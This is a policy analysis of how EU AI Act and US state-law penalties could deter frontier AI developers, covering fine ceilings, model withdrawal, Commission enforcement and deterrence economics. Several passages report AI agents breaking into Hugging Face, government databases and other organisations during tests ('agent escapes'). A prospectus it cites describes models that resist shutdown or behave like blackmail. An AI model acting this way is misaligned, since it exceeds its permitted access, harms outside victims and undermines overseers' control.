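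The time needed to reach a decision will probably raise the maximum fine for these companies. The Commission must investigate, issue preliminary findings and hold a hearing before it can impose a fine, so a case opened in December 2026 would almost certainly not finish that month. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. At that pace, it would decide a case against OpenAI or Anthropic around the end of 2028 and base the maximum fine on the company's 2027 turnover. That maximum would not reflect the company's full size at the time of the decision, but it would be far higher than the maximum at the time of the breach.

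### Whether the parent company's revenue counts

Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", the term that allowed the Court of Justice to use a whole group's turnover in its GDPR cases. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". The Act defines a provider as a person, company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. On a literal reading, the fine could be based on the turnover of only the legal entity that supplies the model.

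The choice matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no other large businesses. The most exposed companies are developers inside big groups, such as xAI, which develops Grok and now belongs to SpaceX.

Two good arguments support the narrow reading. Legislators used "undertaking" in one penalty article and left it out of another, and courts usually assume such differences are deliberate. Courts also expect penalties to have a clear basis in the text. Other parts of the Act mention groups when groups matter, as in the rule Mondaq describes on systems built by the model provider "or a group company".

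The wide reading relies more on the purpose of the law. Fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and 3% of a small subsidiary's turnover would not deter a group with hundreds of billions in revenue. Under the narrow reading, a group could also lower its maximum fine by putting its models into a company that earns very little. The Digital Services Act's main fining article also refers to the turnover of a "provider". In 2024 the Commission reportedly considered counting revenue from SpaceX and Elon Musk's other companies in its case against X under that Act, so it evidently did not think the word "provider" ruled this out.

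No court has decided whether the 3% cap in Article 101 is based on the turnover of the whole group or only of the subsidiary. The Commission will very likely use group turnover, and the Court of Justice has usually supported it on this point in other areas of law. But a company would have a stronger case against this than Meta or ILVA had under the GDPR. The Commission could avoid the dispute by setting a fine below 3% of the subsidiary's own turnover, if that were enough to deter the group.

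### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The Commission can also ask a provider to keep a model off the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. Christoph describes this as the most extreme measure under Article 93, which also allows orders to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists restriction, withdrawal and recall alongside fines, and calls technical discussions with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice".

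For a company that sells mainly AI, losing the EU market could quickly cost more than the highest fine. The figures used here don't include EU revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic, so this estimate assumes that each earns 10% of its revenue there, the share Facebook reported for its advertising. If Anthropic had to withdraw all its models from the EU, it would lose about $18 million in revenue a day at its third-quarter rate, and the total would exceed its current maximum fine in just over a week. OpenAI would lose about $11 million a day and exceed its maximum fine in five weeks.

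These figures overstate the cost of withdrawing a single model, because customers could switch to the company's older models and the company would save some computing costs. Alphabet's maximum fine, about $12 billion, could exceed the cost of withdrawing its newest model, because most of its income comes from advertising that it could continue to sell without that model.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement. This suits AI better than a fine that arrives years later. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, for example, OpenAI quickly made changes to get it back online.

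However, a company could challenge the interim power. Article 101 requires the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings. A temporary ban is arguably neither, and an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not.

The Commission also has limited power to enforce a withdrawal. If a company ignores the request, Article 101 allows another fine of up to 3% of turnover. The article's list of factors for setting amounts mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's usual daily fine for continuing disobedience, but no paragraph in the article lets the Commission impose one. A company could in principle decide that staying on the market was worth the fine, though its business customers and cloud partners would probably be reluctant to keep supplying a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn.

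Withdrawing a model would hurt Europeans too, since many businesses depend on American models. Europe already has trouble accessing some of them. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, US export control orders delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted it could happen again. A company might therefore doubt that the Commission would remove a widely used model, particularly if it could ask for a narrower fix instead.

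### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could request information, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a secure tool for employees to report violations, which could make hidden breaches easier to find.

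The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

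In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The Commission had not named any companies before, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

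On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions: how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest company may report too little.

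The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. California had already sued OpenAI over the same attack on Hugging Face.

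Opinions differ on whether the Commission will impose a fine. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office has an advantage over the GDPR authorities because it does not have to settle its decisions with national regulators through a dispute procedure.

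The United States may also object. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company despite the risk of American objections, but Trump's reaction also explains why it might prefer commitments to a fine in its first AI case. In an open letter in July, researchers and campaigners warned that the system would lose credibility if the Commission never used its penalties.

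### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic's best defence is that the incidents happened during tests. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts also question how far the Commission's powers extend.

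The Commission rejects this view. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. The sources in Bloomberg's report suggest that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the poor assessment would be the breach, regardless of the escaped model's status.

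Article 55 of the Act supports the Commission's position. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling and using them. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. These duties would make little sense if nothing a company did before release could break the Act. The exemption would also not cover tests on a model already on sale.

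The companies can reply that Article 55 applies to the provider of a model, and that a model that has never reached the market has no provider. This argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic than for a new company, since both already sell advanced models in the EU. It would still matter which model escaped, and whether the company had assessed the risks of developing it as part of its work on the models it sells. The Commission's questions about European victims also matter because, according to Regnier, the loss of control has to affect the internal market.

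OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The companies already had to manage these risks, but they could also argue that the Commission cannot penalise conduct from before its fining power began on 2 August. The Commission would do better to show that the failures continued after that date, for example because a company kept testing with the same inadequate safeguards.

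The Commission could avoid some of these difficulties by fining a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The companies answered its formal requests in the autumn, well after its power to fine began. If an answer left out an incident that the company knew about, the Commission could fine the company up to 3% of turnover without proving that the incident itself broke the Act. There is no public evidence that either company gave such an answer.

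## Whether either design deters companies of this size

A company that files one false safety report risks a fine of at most $3 million under any of the three state laws. Under the AI Act, a company with OpenAI's 2025 turnover risks up to $392 million. Whether either penalty deters the company depends on how much it gains from the false report. If the report lets it release a model four weeks early, a modest estimate of the gain is $173 million. But European regulators typically set their largest fines at about 0.4% of turnover, which would be $52 million for OpenAI.

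### One false report under four laws

Suppose a large developer publishes a safety report on a new model and falsely claims to have run certain tests. It files the report in all three states and repeats the claim when the European Commission formally asks about the model. The table counts one violation under each law, assuming that Illinois penalises false statements, as the engrossed bill suggests. It uses valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), and $2.2 trillion for Anthropic, implied by its share price on 3 December.

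| Law | Ceiling | Share of OpenAI's turnover | Share of OpenAI's valuation | Share of Anthropic's turnover | Share of Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 0.02% | 0.00005% |
| New York | $1 million, later $3 million | 0.008%, later 0.02% | 0.00008%, later 0.0002% | 0.02%, later 0.07% | 0.00005%, later 0.0001% |
| Illinois | $1 million, later $3 million | 0.008%, later 0.02% | 0.00008%, later 0.0002% | 0.02%, later 0.07% | 0.00005%, later 0.0001% |
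| AI Act | $392 million for OpenAI, $138 million for Anthropic | 3% | 0.03% | 3% | 0.006% |

The AI Act's maximum fine is a much larger share of turnover than the state laws' caps, but all four ceilings are tiny relative to company valuations. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That added roughly $250 billion to the company's value, about 1,800 times its current maximum fine under the AI Act.

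At $1 million per violation, maximum fines under the fixed cap would match the 3% turnover ceiling only after 392 violations for OpenAI, 600 for a company with $20 billion in turnover, and about 12,100 for Alphabet. If the company with $20 billion in turnover released ten models a year, each with one false report, its fines would take 60 years to reach that ceiling, or about 20 years under New York's higher cap for repeat violations.

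### From the ceiling to the expected penalty

A company deciding whether to lie would not plan on paying the maximum. The calculation below replaces the AI Act's ceiling with a more typical fine and then allows for delay and uncertainty. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Size of the fine.** The Commission fines the company 0.4% of turnover, the median of the ten largest GDPR fines. Its €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover, so 0.4% is not obviously too low. In California, the judge imposes the full $1 million.
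- **Reversal.** There is a 25% chance that a court annuls the fine. By one consultancy's count, 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, as PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) reports. The annulled fines on Amazon and OpenAI alone make up 11%.
- **Delay.** The company pays three years after the release and discounts future money at 10% a year. This is faster than most large GDPR cases, because a company normally has to pay a Commission fine, or guarantee it, while it appeals.
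- **Discovery.** There is a 25% chance that the authority discovers the false report and fines the company. This is a guess, and probably a generous one.

The last column assumes that OpenAI's turnover has grown to $65 billion by the year before the decision. That is plausible, since OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of 2026.

| | California | AI Act, OpenAI's 2025 turnover | AI Act, turnover of $65 billion |
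|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $1 million | $392 million | $1.95 billion |
| Assumed fine | $1 million | $52 million | $260 million |
| After the chance of reversal | $0.75 million | $39 million | $195 million |
| After three years' delay | $0.56 million | $29 million | $147 million |
| After the chance of discovery | $0.14 million | $7.4 million | $37 million |

The expected penalty under the AI Act is therefore about 2% of the ceiling in both columns. It is still more than 50 times California's, even at OpenAI's 2025 turnover.

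### The gain from an early release

A company that shortens testing to release a model early earns extra revenue for the time it would otherwise have spent testing. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that its growth accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue reached $50 billion. Suppose a new model raises that by 10%, or $5 billion a year, and the next model's release date stays the same. Releasing the new model four weeks early would then bring in about $385 million.

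Serving customers also costs money. Financial Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, which leaves 45 cents of each dollar of revenue. If OpenAI keeps the same share, the gain is about $173 million. This may be too low, because some of Anthropic's spending probably went to training, which costs the same whenever the model comes out.

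The 10% is the least certain assumption. A model can disappoint, as GPT-6.2 reportedly did. The gain is $43 million if the new model adds 5% and comes out two weeks early, and $692 million if it adds 20% and comes out eight weeks early. These figures exclude customers who stay for years because the company was first, and the effect of an early lead on the company's valuation.

Even the lowest estimate exceeds all three expected penalties. In the central case, the AI Act fine would not deter even if discovery were certain, because $147 million is less than $173 million. With a 25% chance of discovery, a fine would have to be about $1.2 billion to deter. That is 9.4% of OpenAI's 2025 turnover, which is more than the AI Act allows, but it would be within the limit at a turnover of $65 billion, where it is 1.9%. California would have to penalize about 1,200 separate violations to reach the same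 total.

The percentage design therefore allows the Commission to set a fine large enough to deter this breach once the company's turnover has caught up with its growth, but only if the Commission imposes a much larger share of the maximum than regulators usually have. California's cap is too low to deter the breach when it involves a single report.

The pressure to release early is also strong. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its maximum AI Act fine is 0.2% of that $69.8 billion.

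### Share prices after a fine

A fine could still deter if investors or customers reacted strongly to it. Researchers test this with event studies, which estimate how a company's share price normally moves with the market and then measure how far it departs from that pattern after an announcement.

In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues selected 25 announcements from 277 fines in a public database. All 25 were made in 2019 and concerned listed companies with usable share prices. They left out 2020 because of the pandemic. From the day of the announcement to the third trading day after it, the shares' average return was 0.96 percentage points lower than market movements would predict. Returns were lower than predicted in 19 of the 25 cases.

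The fines averaged about €17 million, or 0.15% of the previous year's turnover, while the average loss in market value was about €1.2 billion. Alphabet's €19 billion loss after a €50 million fine accounts for €760 million of that average, which covers 25 announcements.

If a fine permanently cut OpenAI's value by 1%, its shareholders would lose $12.5 billion, and even a small chance of a fine would outweigh the gain from an early release. But Ford and colleagues found no significant loss by the tenth trading day, when the average abnormal return was slightly positive. The loss may still last, because share prices become noisier over longer periods and the tenth-day figures are compatible with a lasting effect between a loss of about 1.3% and a gain of 1.7%.

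Ford and colleagues tested ten time windows and focused on the one with the largest fall, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The announcements also revealed or confirmed misconduct, so part of the fall may be a reaction to that news rather than to the fine. The study also cannot show whether any company changed its practices.

Investors in larger EU cases seem to react early. Ocepek (2026), in *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement*, studied decisions from 1990 to 2014 against companies that had abused a dominant market position. Only the Commission's decisions, and not the later court rulings, substantially affected share prices. A fine may therefore do most of its damage to the share price long before the company has exhausted its appeals. However, this study too measures shareholders' wealth rather than companies' conduct.

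Deterrence also depends on who is harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied penalties on British financial firms and found that the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but found no such loss when it harmed third parties. A false report about catastrophic risk mainly endangers people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so a frontier developer may not suffer that loss either.

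### Whether companies change their conduct

The best evidence that the GDPR changed companies' behaviour comes from a study of 1,013 American firms, published in the Journal of Business Finance and Accounting. In the week the law became enforceable, the firms that had to comply lost 0.6% to 1.1% of their market value, or $42 billion to $76 billion in total, according to the University of East Anglia. They then invested more in data protection than firms the law did not cover and were less likely to suffer data breaches. The researchers estimate that this kept up to 34 million records a year from leaking.

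Investors also treated breaches as more serious. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports that after a breach, the share prices of firms under the GDPR fell by up to 5.3% over five days, compared with firms outside it. This is consistent with investors expecting large fines. But the study measures the effect of the whole law, including its security duties and breach-reporting requirements, so it cannot show how much of the improvement in cybersecurity came from the fines, or whether a fixed cap would have worked as well.

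Much of the other research on GDPR fines does not measure deterrence. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines had attracted the most empirical attention, but the studies it describes compare amounts across countries or try to predict them. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined website visits after a well-publicised French fine, using about 183,000 weekly observations. It did not measure the companies' data practices, and its method could not separate the effect of the fine from changes already under way.

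Environmental law offers better evidence on whether fining one company affects its peers. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from large American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill, apparently because managers had learned that the regulator was willing to act. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

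That result is encouraging for regulators with limited powers, because it took only ordinary pollution fines, not billions of dollars in penalties. But it may not carry over to frontier AI. The mills regularly measured and reported their discharges, so a regulator could see most violations, whereas an attorney general who reads a false safety report may not notice that it is false. The mills also had less to gain from a violation than a company racing to release a model.

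Whether repeat offending is evidence that fines fail depends on how researchers define a repeat offender. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), John Connor found that about 18% of the companies in his data on international cartels had taken part in more than one. Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, three US Justice Department officials, replied in 2011 that they could find no company that had joined another cartel after an American conviction since 1999. Connor counted companies that belonged to several cartels before anyone had punished them, so his figure is weak evidence about whether punishment works. The officials' result is also limited evidence that fines deter, because the United States imprisons cartel managers as well as fining companies, and undetected cartels never enter the data.

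The large GDPR cases also don't show whether fines deter companies of this size. Uber was fined €290 million in 2024 and €825 million in 2026, but the conduct behind the second fine ended in 2022, so it isn't evidence that the first one failed. Testing deterrence would require comparing what Uber did after 2024 with what it would have done without the first fine, and the dates of the two decisions don't provide that comparison.

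### The economic case against revenue as a base

Some critics of turnover-based fines want stronger deterrence. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) argue in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* that revenue is a poor substitute for the profit a company makes from breaking the law. They studied cartels, in which companies secretly agree to raise prices, and identified three distortions that revenue-based fines cause.

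A ceiling based on total turnover treats diversified companies more harshly than specialised ones. Suppose two developers each earn $5 billion from AI models and file the same false report, but one also earns $95 billion from advertising. A 3% ceiling is $150 million for the specialised company and $3 billion for the diversified one. In principle, such a rule could discourage companies from entering new markets, although Bageri and colleagues doubt that this happens often.

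In the AI case, a reasonable answer to this objection is that a diversified group can use a model throughout its other businesses, so its gain from an early release may be larger than its AI revenue suggests. It can also pay a larger fine without endangering the company. But neither point justifies a ceiling 20 times as high unless the gain is also about 20 times as large.

The second distortion is that, for the same illegal profit, a company with thin margins has more revenue and therefore pays a larger fine. Bageri and colleagues found that, among companies the Commission had punished for cartels, Nippon Electric Glass had revenue of 5.8 times its profit and Panasonic had revenue of 117.4 times its profit. A fine set at the same percentage of revenue would therefore cost Panasonic about 20 times as much relative to profit.

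The gap is smaller for AI companies but still large. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about three times its net profit, so a fine of 3% of turnover would equal about 9% of its profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was 10% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the same fine would equal about 30% of that income. OpenAI had no profit to compare the fine with.

Low profits are a poor guide to what these companies gain by breaking the rules. Unlike a cartel, which raises prices to make money now, an AI developer may accept losses for years to win customers. Its gain then appears mainly in its valuation, and investors pay far more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI than for Alphabet. A turnover-based fine that is heavy relative to OpenAI's profit is therefore still light relative to its value.

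Accounting differences also make turnover-based fines unequal. According to Sacra, Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross, while OpenAI reports them net. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, a maximum fine of 3% of turnover rises by $3.00 for Anthropic and $2.40 for OpenAI.

The third distortion raises prices. If a company expects to lose a share φ of its revenue with probability β, it keeps on average 1 − βφ of each dollar it earns but still pays all its costs. A profit-maximising cartel then behaves as if its cost of producing one more unit, c, had risen to c/(1 − βφ). It sells less and charges more, so customers pay for part of the fine. In one simulation by Bageri and colleagues, with a 40% chance of a fine worth 30% of revenue, consumers lost another 11% of the benefit they still got from buying at the cartel's price.

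This last effect hardly matters for AI fines. If a company has a 25% chance of being fined the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, βφ is 0.0075 and its effective costs rise by less than 1%. With the same chance of a more typical fine of 0.4% of turnover, they rise by about 0.1%.

### Fines based on gain or harm

Bageri and colleagues would base cartel fines on illegal profits or on the loss to consumers, and remove caps if that is politically possible. US law already comes close to the first idea, because it sets the maximum cartel fine at $100 million, twice the cartel's gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest.

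For the false safety report, a ceiling of twice the gain would be $346 million. That would deter the company only if its chance of paying, after discounting for delay, was above 50%. At 25%, the fine would have to be four times the gain. A multiple fixed in law therefore works only if legislators have a fair idea of how often violations are discovered.

Measuring the gain is also harder than in a cartel case. Economists can estimate a cartel's profits by comparing its prices with those in a competitive market. For an early release, they would have to estimate how many customers the company would have won if it had released the model four weeks later, when its rivals might also have released new models. The range above, from $43 million to $692 million, shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions that each side's experts would dispute.

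A fine based on harm covers damage to people outside the market, which a fine based on the company's gain leaves out. It works well for common, moderate harms. If a faulty product injures 1,000 people a year, a court can add up the damage and make the company pay for it.

Catastrophic harm is different because it may never occur, and if it does, the company cannot pay for it. Suppose a false report adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company pays only after a disaster, the most it can lose is what it owns. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On that basis its expected loss would be about $132 million, 13% of the harm it risks. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof: beyond a certain point, a larger fine no longer affects its decisions. (The disaster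 would also destroy much of the company's market value, which is a separate reason for caution, but shareholders cannot lose more than the whole company.)

The alternative is to fine the company for the risk itself, even if nobody has been hurt. If the company adds a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the right fine would be $1 billion. It would be $100 million if the added chance were one in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were one in 100. No court can currently choose between those numbers with any confidence. Turnover is more practical to use because an auditor can confirm it, even though it has no logical connection to the risk.

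### What else might make low caps enough

The best argument for a low cap is that many of the duties are vague. Bageri and colleagues describe a model by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which authorities make mistakes and companies cannot tell whether an action is harmful. The best fine in that model is sometimes zero, because a high one would also stop useful actions. The state laws carry a similar risk, because a higher penalty gives a careful company more reason to promise little in its framework.

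That argument applies to honest disagreements, such as whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not to a company that knowingly reports tests it never ran. Bageri and colleagues make the same distinction for cartels, which are clearly harmful. A law could keep a low cap for ambiguous failures and set a much higher one for deliberate lies, as California's earlier tiers might have allowed.

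Supporters of light penalties could also point out that most developers already do what the law would require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. If so, the penalty rarely has to change what a company does. It matters when a company wants to save money by dropping these practices, and that company has the most to gain from breaking the law.

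Reputation has not been a strong restraint so far. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to TechSpot. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter of the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations, but it still completed a record share sale. Both companies might have grown even faster without the incidents, so this does not show that reputation has no effect, but any damage was too small to stop their rapid growth.

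A partial defence of the state laws is that they work mainly by making facts public so that employees, journalists and prosecutors can act on them. But a low cap deters concealment least when the facts are most damaging. If a company that hides an incident has a 25% chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected penalty is $250,000. If reporting the incident would add more than that to its expected losses in other lawsuits, the company saves money by staying silent, unless it fears fraud claims or a leak.

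California's case against OpenAI shows how large those other losses could be. The state alleges that experimental agents entered government databases containing sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, but anything OpenAI tells the state about its incidents could become evidence against it.

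Investor disclosure rules have much stronger penalties. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus and recover their losses, up to the offering price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public, so its theoretical liability is more than 80,000 times California's cap. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus describe risks, including models that resist being shut down or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

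But these rules only protect investors from surprises. A company that warns shareholders about a risk its models pose to the public has largely met its duty to them, even if it does nothing to reduce that risk. Shareholders also have little direct control over Anthropic, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so it has no such prospectus.

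Later lawsuits can cost far more than the caps. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and adults when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was 1,500 times California's maximum penalty. But only someone who has suffered a loss can bring a private lawsuit. If a company skips its tests and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody can claim damages, even though the company took the same risk as one whose model caused a disaster.

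The claim that fixed caps spare smaller companies is the least convincing. Anthropic argued that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening startups. The $500 million revenue threshold already achieves this. Above the threshold, a fixed cap favours the largest companies, because $1 million is 0.2% of turnover for a developer just over the threshold and 0.0002% for Alphabet. A percentage fine would take the same share of turnover from both. The AI Act is harsher on startups only because of its €15 million alternative, which legislators could remove without changing the 3%.

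### Whether a high maximum helps in bargaining

The main defence of turnover-based fines is that the maximum can influence a company even if the regulator never imposes it. Suppose the Commission asks OpenAI to adopt a new control that costs $20 million. If OpenAI expects that refusing would carry a just over 5% chance of a $392 million fine, agreeing is cheaper. If the most it could be fined is $1 million, refusing saves money even if the penalty is certain.

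A high maximum also lets a regulator raise the fine if a company refuses to cooperate. A regulator with a $1 million cap can't threaten a larger fine once it has imposed the maximum, while the Commission could start with 0.4% of turnover and still have more than six times that amount available.

Two earlier cases fit this account, because in both the threat to the service itself may have mattered more than the threat of a fine. X agreed to limit how it trained Grok after Ireland's regulator intervened, without paying a fine. The regulator could also ask a court to stop the training, as it did in 2024, so it is unclear how much the maximum fine of 4% of turnover contributed. Italy's block on ChatGPT had quick results when the highest possible fine was only €20 million.

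Amazon did not settle, even though Luxembourg's regulator could have fined it about €13.5 billion. The regulator chose €746 million, so Amazon was then fighting over the smaller sum, and five years of litigation were worth the cost. A regulator loses most of the bargaining power of a high maximum once it sets the fine, unless the appeal court can increase it. The EU courts can increase Commission fines, which makes an appeal somewhat riskier for an AI developer than it was for Amazon.

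Companies can also learn from past decisions. If regulators nearly always fine large companies about a tenth of the maximum, a developer's lawyers will plan for a tenth. Fines like Uber's €825 million, which was 46% of the ceiling, make the AI Act more credible than raising its maximum percentage would, since in the central example the Commission needs a fine of only 1.9% of a $65 billion turnover, or 63% of the maximum it can already impose.
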